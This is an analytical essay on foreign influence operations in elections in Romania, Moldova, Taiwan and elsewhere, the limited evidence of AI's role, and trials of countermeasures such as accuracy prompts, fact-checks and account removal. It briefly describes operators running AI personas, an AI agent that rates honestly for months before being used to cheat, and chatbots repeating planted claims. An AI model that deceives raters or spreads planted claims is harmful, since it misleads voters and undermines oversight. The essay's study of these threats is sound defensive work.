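Călin Georgescu, whom BROD's *Undermining democracy* (2024) describes as a previously marginal figure with anti-Western views, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 22.9% of the vote. Two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the result. According to the Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia’s Digital Trace in Romania’s Political Crisis*, the court cited opaque use of digital technology and AI in the campaign, and violations involving "state actors". Other Romanian authorities identified the state as Russia.

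Preliminary evidence in *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) points to three methods, all on TikTok. A network of coordinated accounts generated fake engagement, which triggered TikTok's search recommendations. Small influencers took part in at least one undisclosed campaign, which praised an ideal candidate without naming him. Supporters used livestream gifts, which viewers buy with TikTok's coins, to amplify political content.

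None of this needs generative AI. Romanian intelligence documents mention 25,000 bot accounts that suddenly became active weeks before the vote, a disputed figure that *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) repeats. But a bot that likes posts doesn't write anything or choose whom to persuade, and people made the influencers' videos. The Institute for the Study of War cites an investigation into AdNow, an advertising company with reported ties to the Kremlin, which directed at least €2 million to far-right Romanian media and influencers between 2016 and 2024.

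*Președinta CCR vorbește despre anularea alegerilor din 2024* (Ilie, 2026) reports that Simina Tănăsescu, the president of Romania's Constitutional Court, said in November 2026 that the annulment of the 2024 election had drawn the world's attention to the risks of digital technology and AI. The methods known to have been used are good evidence of the risks of digital technology, but not of those of AI.

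The only available figure for reach comes from a weak source, the news aggregator ChainCatcher, which cites a French government report. It says that Georgescu's hashtag got 73.2 million views in seven days, in a country with about 9 million TikTok users. That would be about eight views per user, although the count may include bots, opponents and people abroad. According to the University of Portsmouth's *Why Romania’s election was annulled and what happens next*, TikTok says that from September 2024 it removed nearly 45 million fake likes in Romania and blocked over 400,000 spam accounts, but these figures don't include the fake activity it missed.

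Nobody has measured how many votes the campaign moved, but Georgescu would have missed the runoff with roughly 350,000 fewer. He received a little over 2 million of the about 9.4 million votes cast, and the third-place candidate had about 19.2%. The campaign would therefore have had to supply about one in six of his votes to get him into the runoff. It could have done so, since few voters had heard of him a few weeks earlier, but a genuine protest vote could also explain his lead.

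The annulment cancelled every vote, including those of some 7 million people who hadn't chosen Georgescu. The authorities then barred him from the rerun in May 2025, which Nicușor Dan won. The far right still received a much larger share of the vote than before, according to CMPF's *Romania 2026* (2026).

Romanian officials have since given differing accounts of the cancelled 2024 presidential election. In September 2025, the general prosecutor blamed a Russian campaign that used bots and trolls, according to Romania Insider's *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025). On 27 November 2026, President Dan said the election was annulled because of undeclared campaign spending, not Russian influence, according to Popescu's *Nicușor Dan* (2026). Six days later, he said that Georgescu had links with Russia and had benefited from a Russian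 disinformation campaign, according to 24 Канал's *Російський слід у виборах Румунії* (2026).

Dan's statements are compatible, because a candidate can hide his spending and also receive foreign help, but voters can't check them. Dan first suggested that a full report would probably appear by the end of January 2026, according to the Green European Journal's *The Unfinished Story of Romania’s Annulled Election*. Digi24's *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport* (2026) reports that it was still missing two years after the annulment. Meanwhile, the far-right party AUR has published its own report of over 400 pages. Rachieru (2026), in *Ce cuprinde raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024*, describes its accusations against the court, the secret services and the European Commission.

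Romania Insider reports that the annulment gravely damaged Romanians' trust in the democratic process. That is plausible, but the damage is not obvious in Eurobarometer's figures for trust in the government, which were already low before the annulment. Confidence in elections, which these figures don't measure, may have fallen further.

### Why Moldova's election ended differently

The Media Literacy Index puts trust in others at 12.1% in both Moldova and Romania. The match may not be real, because the Open Society Institute – Sofia estimated missing figures for the index and doesn't mark which ones. Separately, the Council of Europe's *How citizens recognise false news* found that distrust of the media is widespread in Moldova and that people often respond passively to disinformation.

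Moldova's pro-European governing party kept its majority in the parliamentary election of September 2025, with about half the vote and 55 of 101 seats, despite a large Russian campaign. The authorities accused Russia of buying votes as well as spreading propaganda online, so the campaign again relied a good deal on people and money. It is unclear how much AI contributed. The case of the former Sputnik Moldova editor who used Claude to rewrite news doesn't resolve this, because Anthropic's cases concern misuse that the company stopped after the election.

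If trust was equally low in Romania and Moldova, it cannot explain why the outcomes differed, but the type of election might. In Romania, Georgescu needed only to finish in the top two of 13 candidates, and he finished about 4 percentage points ahead of third place. In Moldova, a shift of 4 points away from the governing party would have cost it about four seats and left it with roughly 51, the smallest possible majority. An operation that persuaded the same share of voters in both countries could therefore have put a candidate into the runoff in Romania and narrowly failed to end the governing party's majority in Moldova.

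Moldova also had a warning from Romania, where Georgescu had risen from obscurity in a couple of weeks, ten months before Moldovans voted. Romania had acted only after people had voted, but in the last days before Moldova's vote, its election commission barred two pro-Russian parties over alleged illegal funding. Those parties' supporters lost a choice and could reasonably resent it, but everyone else's vote was left intact.

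The press may have mattered too. In 2021 Reporters Without Borders ranked Romania 48th for press freedom and Moldova 91st. By 2026 Romania was 49th and Moldova had risen to 31st (Resource Centre on Media Freedom, 2026). But the Media Literacy Index, which gives Romania 37 points and Moldova 31, would have predicted the opposite result. Most of that gap comes from pupils' reading scores and Freedom House's press rating, which is better for Romania.

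Two elections can't show which of these differences was decisive. They do show that countries with similar trust can have very different outcomes.

### Finland and Sweden

Finland is among the most trusting countries in Europe, but it hasn't faced an operation like the one in Romania. Dragomir and colleagues report that it had not faced a massive foreign campaign in the years before their 2024 study, despite its difficult relationship with Russia. False stories about Finland's activities against Russia did circulate when it applied to join NATO. In the 2023 parliamentary election there was little manipulation apart from an increase in fake and troll accounts. They don't report how much of that activity used AI.

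The Finnish state did little against disinformation beyond its well-known media education. Dragomir and colleagues describe official responses as limited until recently, and the country had only one independent fact-checking organisation, Faktabaari, and no lasting system for funding such work. They suggest that high trust may have led people to think disinformation was marginal and not worth checking.

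After Finland's 2023 election, news outlets found that several new ministers had referred to the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing Europeans with immigrants. Finns had elected these politicians, so a defence against foreign operators wouldn't have helped. The case gives some support to the idea that trust makes people complacent, though the link is the researchers' interpretation and not something they measured.

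From late 2021, Sweden faced a sustained campaign of videos and posts, many in Arabic, that accused its social services of kidnapping Muslim children. Swedish law allows the authorities to take a child of any religion into care if the child is at serious risk, and a court has to approve the decision. Some of the videos showed children whom the authorities had removed from their families, so the falsehood was mainly in the reason given for the removals. People shared the videos and protested in several Swedish cities.

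This campaign began almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT and used real footage and real parents' anger, so AI contributed little or nothing to its initial success. The government publicly denied the accusation in Arabic and other languages, and a new Psychological Defence Agency, which opened in January 2022, took up the case. There seems to be no good measurement of how many parents believed the claim or avoided the social services because of it.

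Sweden's high average trust didn't protect it, because the campaign targeted a minority. Some of the families came from countries where people have good reason to fear officials, and a family that has never dealt with the Swedish social services has little else to judge them by. If a group makes up 5% of the population and 20% of its members trust others, compared with 65% of everyone else, the national average is 62.75%, almost exactly the Media Literacy Index's figure for Sweden. If trust within the group then halved, the average would drop by only half a percentage point, too little for an ordinary national survey to detect.

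Language can also separate a group from the institutions that most people trust. Bogdan (2023), in *Resilience to Disinformation*, notes that disinformation in Finland also targeted Russians living there.

### Who resists Russian narratives in Lithuania

Skučienė, Brazienė and Vencius (2025), in *Resilience of Socially Vulnerable Populations to Disinformation in Lithuania*, measured such differences within one country. In a representative survey in 2024, they asked people whether they agreed with three statements that reflect Russian narratives. The first was that sanctions on Russia had failed and mainly harmed Lithuanians through higher prices. The second was that Lithuanian politicians cared too much about Ukraine, and the third was that these politicians talked about the Russian threat to frighten people instead of reducing poverty.

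The researchers compared groups by their odds, here the number of people who totally agreed divided by the number who totally disagreed. For the statement on sanctions, the odds were 2.8 times as high among people with secondary education or less as among university graduates. People who rated their own living standards as good had less than a fifth of the odds of those who rated them as bad. Adults under 35 had less than half the odds of older people.

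The survey measured trust in the government by asking whether it would be able to care for all its citizens in a crisis. Adults under 35 had about twice the odds of disagreeing. The published table shows the same for people with good living standards, but the article's conclusion says that dissatisfied people trusted the government less. If the table is right, the groups most resistant to the Russian narratives were, surprisingly, also the most doubtful about the government.

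This counts against the simple idea that people accept hostile propaganda because they distrust their government. But the question concerned only the government's ability to cope in a crisis, which a young person might doubt while trusting the courts and the news. The analysis also compares groups, so it doesn't show whether the individuals who doubted the government were the ones who rejected the narratives.

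The three statements are also an imperfect measure of vulnerability because they are partly opinions. A pensioner who can't afford her heating might blame the sanctions without having seen Russian propaganda. The survey didn't test AI-made content or count how many respondents had encountered a campaign. Skučienė and colleagues recommend better protection against poverty, but their results can't show that it would make people less receptive.

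### Taiwan's 2024 election

Trust in Taiwan's elections depends heavily on party. A poll by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, found that voters as a whole trusted the electoral process around the presidential and legislative elections of January 2024. But 57% of supporters of the Kuomintang (KMT), which favours closer ties with China, distrusted the electoral system. Two thirds of supporters of the smaller Taiwan People's Party (TPP) trusted it (Niven 2024, *How Taiwan Should Combat China's Information War*).

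ASPI's *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* (2024) describes two networks that worked against Taiwan's governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP). One, known as Spamouflage, promoted a 318-page "secret history" that falsely accused the outgoing president of corruption and promiscuity. Before YouTube suspended its channels, they posted at least 490 videos about the document in a week, some with AI-generated presenters. Microsoft's *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content* (2024) also reports a surge of AI content. Microsoft's analysts had not previously seen a state use such material to try to influence a foreign election.

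The second network spread a fake DNA test meant to prove that the DPP's candidate, William Lai, had an illegitimate child. The test was a table of numbers, which can be forged without AI. Inauthentic accounts mentioned the story nearly 20,000 times, including over 13,000 times on the eve of the election. The China Times, a Taiwanese newspaper with close ties to Beijing, reported the allegation that same day, which could have brought it to readers who had never seen the fake accounts.

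Lai won the presidency, but the DPP lost its majority in the legislature. ASPI thinks the campaigns probably had little effect and that domestic policies and the cost of living more likely explain the lost seats. It credits Taiwan's civil organisations and, in part, the government, which warned the public about interference and acted against fake polls.

Niven is more worried. People who had switched from the DPP to either of the other two parties most often cited a conspiracy theory that DPP corruption had led to dangerous vaccines. Belief in this theory correlated at −0.62 with satisfaction with Taiwan's democracy, which is far stronger than the usual correlation between trust and belief in conspiracy theories. But people who already disliked the government may have found the theory convenient. Taiwan News reported that Doublethink Lab's analysts admitted they found it hard to separate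 genuine opinion from manipulation.

The best measurement of effect comes from an earlier election and involves no AI. In *How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters*, Kao (2026) gave Taiwanese voters incentives to read political news from the China Times on a special website before the 2020 election, while a comparison group read its entertainment news. Kao tracked their browsing and surveyed them before and after. Among people who had not intended to vote for the candidate Beijing preferred, 15.9% moved towards him after two weeks. Nearly all the effect occurred among people with no party affiliation and those already friendly to China. People sceptical of China hardly moved, and some became more hostile to it.

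Kao's experiment measures whether people accept a message, not how many people it reaches, but it suggests that a voter's opinion of the source, or of the country behind it, matters more than whether she trusts people in general.

### What GoLaxy planned and what it did

GoLaxy, a Beijing technology company, sells systems for monitoring and influencing opinion. Its leaked documents, which run to 399 pages, seem to describe the kind of automated operation that researchers have feared. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson made them public in *The GoLaxy Documents*. The table compares the plans for Taiwan with the evidence of what happened. It draws on Doublethink Lab's analysis, which appears in The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), and on The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025).

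| Task | What the documents describe | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Files on 170 politicians; about 23 million household records | A weekly report on 634,448 online items before the election |
| Choosing targets | Sorting people in the news into hardliners, friendly, swing and objective, with at least 1,000 in each group | None published |
| Writing messages | AI text in several styles for different audiences | Advice on messages in December 2023; unclear who used it |
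| Running personas | At least 100 invented people who speak Mandarin, Hoklo and English | Four accounts that researchers attribute to the company |
| Distribution | Hundreds of automated accounts under central control | Unclear whether the company used its system on Taiwan |

There is solid evidence of surveillance but only thin evidence of persuasion. Some of the documents are sales material, which tends to promise more than a company can deliver. The documents also show that GoLaxy struggled to build large numbers of convincing accounts without alerting the platforms. AI could write a persona's posts, but the company still needed separate devices, foreign phone numbers and disguised internet connections to keep the accounts active.

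GoLaxy has run influence campaigns before. The documents describe its attempt to spread Elon Musk's praise for China's pandemic policies through fake Facebook accounts, an effort that apparently made little difference. The company denies building a bot network or doing any work on elections. Axios could not verify the documents, but its article *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* described GoLaxy as using a DeepSeek reasoning model to create personas that it allegedly deployed before Taiwan's election. DeepSeek released its first open reasoning model in January 2025, a year after the vote, so GoLaxy can't have used that model for the election.

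The evidence from Taiwan's election suggests that a Chinese company wanted to automate influence and that other Chinese networks used AI to make videos. It doesn't establish that Taiwan can withstand a fully automated operation, because it doesn't show that one reached Taiwanese voters and failed.

### Why known operations are a biased sample

Researchers can study only the operations that somebody noticed, which creates selection bias because these may differ systematically from the ones nobody noticed. Suppose 20 of 100 operations succeed, and investigators catch 80% of the failures but only 25% of the successes. They would know about 64 failures and 5 successes, and would put the success rate at 7% instead of 20%.

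The AI companies' lists may contain too many clumsy failures, but a list of famous cases will contain too many apparent successes. Romania's case became famous because an unexpected candidate, Georgescu, won, and officials then looked closely at how he had done it. If he had come fifth, the same fake accounts might have attracted hardly any attention.

Detection also varies between countries and over time. Taiwan has several groups that specialise in finding Chinese operations, so more are found there than would be in a country without such groups. In the United States, the Trump administration dismantled teams at the State Department, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA that had warned the public about foreign campaigns, according to The New York Times. *The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025) adds that platforms have cut back their own teams. As a result,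 the number of known operations could fall even if the actual number rises.

Even a complete list of operations would be a poor guide to vulnerability, because attackers choose their targets for strategic reasons. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of changing an election result worth 100 to him in one country, and a 20% chance of changing one worth 10 in another. The first attempt is worth 5 to him on average and the second 2, so he attacks the first country even though it is more resilient. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would target its elections even if most attempts failed. Russia's priorities at the time may explain Finland's quiet 2023 election as much as Finns' trust in one another does.

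Frequent attacks may also lower social trust, as they perhaps did in Lithuania, but people who face them every year may learn to spot them.

### The three views and the cases

The table sets the five cases side by side.

| Case | Trust | Main methods | Role of AI | Reach or effect | State's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania, 2024 | Low | Fake accounts, paid influencers, livestream gifts | Not shown | Reported 73.2 million hashtag views in a week; votes moved unknown | Annulled the vote |
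| Moldova, 2025 | Low, though one figure may be an estimate | Vote buying, online propaganda | Unclear | Governing party kept its majority | Barred two parties before the vote |
| Finland, 2023 | High | Fake and troll accounts | Unclear | Little manipulation found | Limited, apart from media education |
| Sweden, from 2021 | High on average | Real videos with a false explanation | Little or none at first | Protests; belief not measured | Public denials, new agency |
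| Taiwan, 2024 | Divided by party | Mass posting, forged documents, videos | Some video presenters | Nearly 20,000 posts about one forgery; votes moved unknown | Public warnings, action on fake polls |

Disruption was most serious in Romania and least serious in Finland, which fits the view that low trust leaves a society exposed, but the difference may partly reflect the strength of the attacks. Russia mounted large campaigns in Romania and Moldova and apparently not in Finland. Moldova shows that a low-trust country can withstand such a campaign. Sweden fits the view better if one looks at the people the campaign addressed instead of the whole country. The Lithuanian survey is hard to reconcile with the view, because doubt about the government was more common in the groups that resisted Russian narratives.

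The second view, that trust can be exploited, can hold even in low-trust countries. Romanian influencers could promote an ideal candidate to followers who probably thought little of parliament but liked the influencers. Kao's experiment gives some support to the idea that distrust can protect, since voters sceptical of China resisted a newspaper that leaned towards Beijing. They distrusted a source that deserved it. Voters without a party may have been just as suspicious of politics in general, but the newspaper still swayed them.

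The third view, that trust is the target, best fits what happened after the votes. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes foreign narratives in Taiwan that were meant to undermine trust in democracy itself more than to promote a candidate. In Romania, a campaign apparently meant to elect a candidate ended in a dispute over whether the state had stolen the election. The court, the delayed report and AUR all contributed to that dispute, so the operators were not responsible for all of the loss of trust.

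Taiwan had a similar dispute on a smaller scale. After the Taiwan People's Party lost, claims of electoral fraud spread among the party's voters, most of whom had trusted the electoral process at the time. Niven expected their trust to have fallen since. But supporters of a losing party often doubt the result even without foreign influence.

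## Which countermeasures work where trust is low, and where it is high

Countermeasures against influence operations differ in how much trust they need. If voters don't believe an election authority, its denials achieve little, but a platform can delete a fake account whether or not anyone believes the platform. This suggests low-trust countries should rely less on official statements and more on trusted local messengers, people's own judgement and stopping material before it spreads. The trials so far broadly support that advice, but few measured trust and hardly any used AI-made material.

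### Whose trust a measure needs

Official warnings, fact-checks, an election authority's rebuttals and labels on AI-made posts all depend on people believing the source. Accuracy prompts, which remind people to consider whether a post is true before they share it, need only the user's own judgement. The same is largely true of literacy tips and of prebunking, which means warning people about a false claim or a manipulation technique before they meet it. Platforms can remove fake accounts, AI companies can ban operators, and cameras can attach proof of a file's origin, all without asking the public to trust anyone's word about a particular claim.

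In the earlier example of Country B, the health ministry's correction changed the minds of 25,000 of the 100,000 believers when trust in the ministry was high, but only 5,000 when it was low. If platforms had removed enough fake accounts to cut the claim's reach by a quarter, they would have kept 25,000 people from believing it at either level of trust. When trust was low, cutting the reach by 5% would have reduced the number of believers as much as the correction did.

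This assumes that the people who no longer see the claim would have been as likely as anyone else to believe it. Removal also has to come early, but a ministry can correct a claim that has already spread.

### Accuracy prompts and tips in 16 countries

In *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, Arechar, Allen and colleagues tested two measures that rely on people's own judgement. Between February and April 2021, they showed 34,286 social media users ten true and ten false headlines about COVID-19. One group rated the headlines' accuracy, and the others said how likely they would be to share each one. Of those asked about sharing, some had no preparation, some first judged the accuracy of a single unrelated headline, and some first read four short tips for spotting false news.

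The researchers measured sharing discernment, the gap between people's willingness to share true headlines and their willingness to share false ones. Judging one unrelated headline widened the gap by about 17%, mostly because people became less willing to share false headlines. The tips widened it by about 8%.

The accuracy prompt contains no information about the headlines that follow. It helps because people share posts they would recognise as false if they stopped to think, so its effect depends on how many false posts they can recognise. Suppose people in each of two countries would share 50 of 100 false posts when not thinking about accuracy. If they can recognise 80% of false posts in the first country and 40% in the second, a perfect reminder would stop 40 shares in the first and only 20 in the second. The real results fit this account, as the prompt had more effect in countries where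 people were much better at judging accuracy than at choosing accurate posts to share. This difference explains about 58% of the variation in the prompt's effect between countries (a correlation of 0.76).

The prompt worked less well in countries that were poorer, more corrupt and less politically open. Such countries also tend to have less trust, but the prompt's effect didn't closely match levels of trust in strangers. The Philippines and Brazil are both among the least trusting countries in the world, yet the Philippines seems to have had the sixth-largest effect of the 16 countries and Brazil the fourteenth. China, where most people say in surveys that strangers can be trusted, came tenth. The effect of the tips didn't vary measurably between countries.

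Arechar and colleagues also asked people about trust, and found no robust evidence that it changed the effect of either measure. Trust also didn't predict how well people told true headlines from false ones. But the survey question asked how much people trusted those they dealt with in daily life. The researchers call this generalized trust, though it is closer to particularized trust. None of the 20 characteristics they examined was trust in institutions or the media, so the experiment can't show whether prompts work for people who trust neither.

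Prompts may also work least well against convincing propaganda. Across the 45 headlines, the more accurate a headline seemed, the less the prompt reduced sharing. Prompts would therefore reduce the sharing of convincing AI-written text less than the sharing of crude inventions. This is an inference, because the headlines were not AI-made and people only said what they would share. However, an earlier experiment on Twitter found that prompts changed what people actually shared.

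*Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* reports an experiment comparing people who had read advice on recognising AI images, people who had read general advice on false information, and people who had read neither. Both kinds of advice lowered belief in the false AI-made items. The specific advice did more to help people tell these items from real headlines, and people who remembered more of it did better. The specific advice will probably become outdated quickly, because the flaws it describes tend to disappear as image models improve.

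### Fact-checks from a messenger people trust

A fact-check can work in a country with little institutional trust if it comes from a source people believe. *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp* (Bowles, Larreguy and Liu, 2020) describes an experiment in Zimbabwe with Kubatana, a civil society organisation that sends human rights news to 27,000 WhatsApp subscribers. The country had just entered its first COVID-19 lockdown, and low trust in the government threatened compliance. Over two weeks, Kubatana sent one message on how the virus spreads and another that debunked fake cures. Each message went to a random half of its subscriber lists on Monday and to the rest on Saturday, and a survey on Thursday compared the two groups.

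People who had already received the message scored 0.26 standard deviations, or about 7 percentage points, higher on factual questions than those still waiting for it. The researchers also estimated how many people were breaking the lockdown. Because people might not admit to this, the researchers gave some respondents a list of four harmless activities and others the same list plus visiting friends or relatives, and asked only how many they had done. If the averages were 2.00 and 2.37, for example, that would mean 37% had made such a visit, without any respondent having to say so directly. By this method, 37% of those still waiting for the message had broken the rules, compared with 7% of those who had received it.

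A fall of 30 points is remarkably large for one WhatsApp message, and an effect of that size probably won't generalise. Only 868 people, 1 to 2% of subscribers, answered the survey, and list experiments give imprecise estimates. The respondents had also chosen to hear from Kubatana, so the trial measured the effect of a trusted messenger on its own followers, not on people who have never heard of the organisation.

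A longer trial in South Africa addressed another problem, that few people look for fact-checks. *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks* (Bowles, Croke and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisation Africa Check sent people three fact-checks every two weeks for six months. The sample was 8,947 adult Facebook users, according to J-PAL's *Combating Misinformation using Fact-Checking via WhatsApp in South Africa*. Some received a one-sentence summary of each check with a link, and others received a podcast. The podcast had a long version, a short version and a version whose presenters sympathised with people who had been fooled because they feared for their families. Some participants could also earn small sums in quizzes about the fact-checks.

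The fact-checks made people better at spotting false stories that Africa Check had not covered, especially when they had a financial reason to pay attention. The short texts and the sympathetic podcast worked best. People came to trust social media less but didn't change where they got their news or how often they verified it, so the fact-checks probably lowered acceptance of false claims without reducing their reach.

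Two findings are encouraging for countries with little trust. People who received the texts did not systematically lose confidence in true stories, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious. They also viewed the South African government more favourably and reported following more of its COVID-19 rules. If false stories had been making them think worse of the government than it deserved, independent fact-checkers may have restored trust in it, which the government could not have done by praising itself.

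Fact-checks can also work where trust is higher. Arechar and colleagues cite experiments in Britain, South Africa, Argentina and Nigeria in which people believed false claims less after seeing fact-checks. The evidence from China, where reported trust is high, is weaker. In *Does fact-checking COVID-19 fake news on social media correct readers’ false beliefs?*, the share of young people who believed a false story fell from 25.1% to 17.7% after they saw a fact-check. Among those who saw none, it rose from 34.4% to 38%. The difference between these changes is 11 points in favour of the fact-check, but the groups were not alike at the start, when 43% of the first and only 19% of the second rejected the story.

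False beliefs about disputed elections are harder to correct. *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation* (Nyhan, Stainfield and Weaver, 2024) notes that corrections before or after exposure have reduced false beliefs about climate change and public health, and reviews tests of nine interventions to see whether the same is true of elections. After Americans read politicians' claims of fraud in 2018, fact-checking tweets did not measurably restore their confidence in elections. Clayton and Willer (2023) found that Republican voters' faith in elections rose after they saw statements from Republican politicians affirming that the 2020 election was legitimate. An election authority that half the country distrusts may therefore do better to have a credible member of the losing side vouch for the result than to repeat its own denial of fraud.

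High trust helps officials rebut false claims, but nobody has measured this advantage well. When a campaign claimed that Swedish social services kidnapped Muslim children, the government could publicly deny it, and most Swedes would have believed the denial, but the families the campaign addressed were less likely to believe it. A government in a high-trust country may therefore need a trusted intermediary like Kubatana to reach a distrustful minority.

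### School courses in Bihar and Finland

Until recently, media literacy training had a poor record in lower-trust countries. Badrinathan's *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* describes a trial of 1,224 people during India's 2019 elections, in which some received an hour of in-person training. The training had no overall effect. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) reports that most earlier attempts in poorer countries also had none. Tips had helped Indians who were urban, online and spoke English, but tips and prebunking failed when researchers tried them offline with other Indians.

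Amar and colleagues suspected that an hour was too short. They worked with a state agency in Bihar, one of India's least developed states, to teach a course on health misinformation to pupils aged 13 to 18. The trial covered about 13,500 pupils in 583 villages. Pupils in randomly chosen villages attended four 90-minute classes over 14 weeks, with homework in between, while the others had classes in conversational English. Because both groups got extra teaching and attention from an official programme, these can't explain the difference between their results.

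Pupils who were offered the course improved by 0.32 standard deviations at telling true information from false and deciding what to share. If scores follow a bell curve, about 63% of these pupils would do better than the median pupil in the English classes. They also relied less on alternative medicine for serious illnesses, which matters because 55% of the comparison group believed that exorcism can cure snake bites.

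In a follow-up survey of 2,059 pupils four months later, the improvement in discernment was still 0.26 standard deviations, and 0.31 for political news, which the course had not covered. The pupils' parents had also become better at discernment, so a school course may reach adults who would never attend one.

Such courses may still depend on trust. Amar and colleagues think the state agency's backing gave the course legitimacy and kept attendance up, and they consider a respected teacher part of the method. The trial doesn't show what would happen if parents thought the agency was spreading propaganda. It also provides little direct evidence about AI-run operations, since only one pupil in ten owned a mobile phone.

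Finland is the usual model for this kind of education. Its schools have long taught media literacy, and the Open Society Institute – Sofia recommends following its example and starting early. The institute also says the Finnish government regards the public education system as a main tool against information warfare. Finland ranked first in the Media Literacy Index from 2017 until 2026, when Denmark moved ahead by a fraction of a point.

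That ranking is almost no evidence of whether Finnish media education works. The index doesn't measure what pupils learn about the media, so a country could abolish its media classes and keep its place. Amar and colleagues write that before their trial nobody had rigorously tested a sustained classroom programme of this kind, although Finland, Estonia and New Jersey already had such programmes. Finland's resilience might come from its media classes, good schooling in general, its free press or not having faced a massive campaign.

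The best evidence for the Finnish approach comes from Bihar, which is very different from Finland. Finnish pupils probably have less to gain, because they start with better schools and more reliable news. Finland could measure their gains by introducing its next course in a random half of its schools a year before the rest.

Lower-trust countries also face a political obstacle. Schoenberger reports the worry that governments may not adopt the Bihar course if their own politicians produce false information or benefit from it. Where the government controls much of the media, it could use such a course to teach children that independent newspapers are the ones publishing lies.

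### Notes written by users, and chatbots that argue

Where people trust neither officials nor journalists, they might trust one another's combined judgement. Arechar and colleagues averaged ordinary participants' accuracy ratings for each headline. With 15 ratings per headline, a randomly chosen true headline had a higher average than a randomly chosen false one over 90% of the time in almost every country studied. With 10 ratings, the figure was over 80% in all of them. Such ratings could help countries with few professional fact-checkers.

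However, the participants had no reason to cheat, while an operator on a real platform would. The thousand fake accounts that the Malaysian election platform managed would easily outvote fifteen honest raters. Arechar and colleagues suggest assigning posts to raters at random, so that raters can't choose what to attack, and counting only the ratings of people with a good track record. AI weakens the second safeguard, because an agent can rate honestly for months before an operator uses it to cheat.

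X's Community Notes is a system of this kind. Users propose notes that add context to misleading posts. To keep one political camp from outvoting the other, X displays a note only when people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) found that Americans of both parties trusted such notes more than a simple warning that a post might be misleading, partly because the notes explain what is wrong.

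But Chuai and colleagues (2024) found no clear evidence that introducing notes reduced engagement with misleading posts, and suggested that most posts had already spread by the time a note appeared. The requirement for agreement could also be a problem in a deeply divided country. If the two camps never agree about a false claim, X never shows the note, and the claims they disagree about may be the most harmful.

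Meta announced in January 2025 that it would cut back its content moderation and move to community notes. Fact-checkers warned that this would spread disinformation, according to CIIA's *What Meta's new fact checking policy means for the Global South*. Notes and fact-checks can support each other, because note writers need reliable sources to link to. A country with few such sources would lose more if a platform replaced fact-checks with notes.

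Chatbots can also argue against false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. GPT-4 Turbo then replied to their reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. The effects of most other countermeasures fade faster. People who believe conspiracy theories also tend to distrust the institutions that usually issue corrections.

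Using chatbots to argue against conspiracy beliefs might suit low-trust countries, since the comparison of Denmark and Romania gave little sign that people who distrust parliament also distrust AI. But it works only for people who agree to the conversation, and a believer who suspects that the chatbot's owner is part of the conspiracy can end it. Influence operators can also use persuasive chatbots, as the Iranian exile group did when it had Claude talk to an activist's contacts, and a chatbot that has picked up a planted claim will use it in its arguments.

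### Removing accounts and proving where a file came from

Cutting an operation's reach should help in every country, because people can't believe a post they never see. YouTube suspended the Spamouflage channels that attacked Taiwan's government, and AI companies have banned operators before they found an audience. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts, and McCabe and colleagues (2024) found that misinformation then circulated less on the platform. It is hard to attribute the drop entirely to the removals, because the dispute over the election was also dying down, and many of these accounts belonged to real people.

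Removals and bans have practical limits at any level of trust. TikTok removed nearly 45 million fake likes in Romania but still failed to stop the coordinated accounts that promoted Georgescu. AI companies can't ban operators from using models they have already downloaded, so company bans will probably become less effective as downloadable models improve.

These measures can work even when people don't believe the platform or the government, but they still need public consent. Someone has to give the platform or the government the power to remove content, and the public or the next government can take that power away. The Trump administration dismantled the American teams that warned the public about foreign campaigns. Meta chose to cut back its moderation, but it did so after years of complaints that moderators were censoring conservatives.

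People are least likely to consent to countermeasures where trust is low. Those who already think the government silences its critics will take the removal of a critical account as proof, and they may be right. In 2022 Russia made it a crime to spread "false information" about its armed forces, and used the law against people who described the war accurately. Countermeasures can do serious harm even under an honest government, as they did in Romania when a court annulled an election and officials later gave differing accounts of the reason.

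A distrusted government can lower this risk by acting only on behaviour and leaving decisions about content to others. Showing that one operator runs 500 accounts is easier than showing that the accounts are wrong about the economy, and it doesn't require judging a foreign operator's political opinions. Publishing the evidence and letting people appeal to a court would allow sceptics to check the government's claims. Nobody seems to have tested whether these safeguards make removal more acceptable in a low-trust country. The milder measures meet little resistance. In the 16-country experiment, 84% of people who saw the accuracy prompt and 97% of those who saw the tips felt neutral or positive about them.

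Some countermeasures use cryptography to prove a file's origin instead of removing content. When someone takes a picture, the camera calculates a short code from the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If an operator has changed even one pixel, the code no longer matches. A newspaper can sign its videos in the same way, and a forger who copies its logo still can't forge its signature.

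Cameras that cryptographically sign their footage could reduce the liar's dividend. A minister filmed taking a bribe would find it harder to call the video a deepfake if the file carried a valid signature from the camera. Viewers still have to trust whoever made the camera or issued the signing keys, but they don't have to trust the journalist who publishes the video.

A signature shows where a file came from, not whether the story told about it is true. The Swedish campaign used real videos of real children, which would have passed a signature check. Most genuine files have no signature, and a screenshot removes the signature from those that do, so a missing signature doesn't prove that a file is fake. People may still treat it as a reason for doubt. Feng and colleagues (2023) found that information about a file's origin made American and British social media users more doubtful of deceptive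 media, but incomplete information also made them doubt honest media. Signatures could also be dangerous if they helped an authoritarian government identify whoever filmed its police.

### When countermeasures make people doubt the truth

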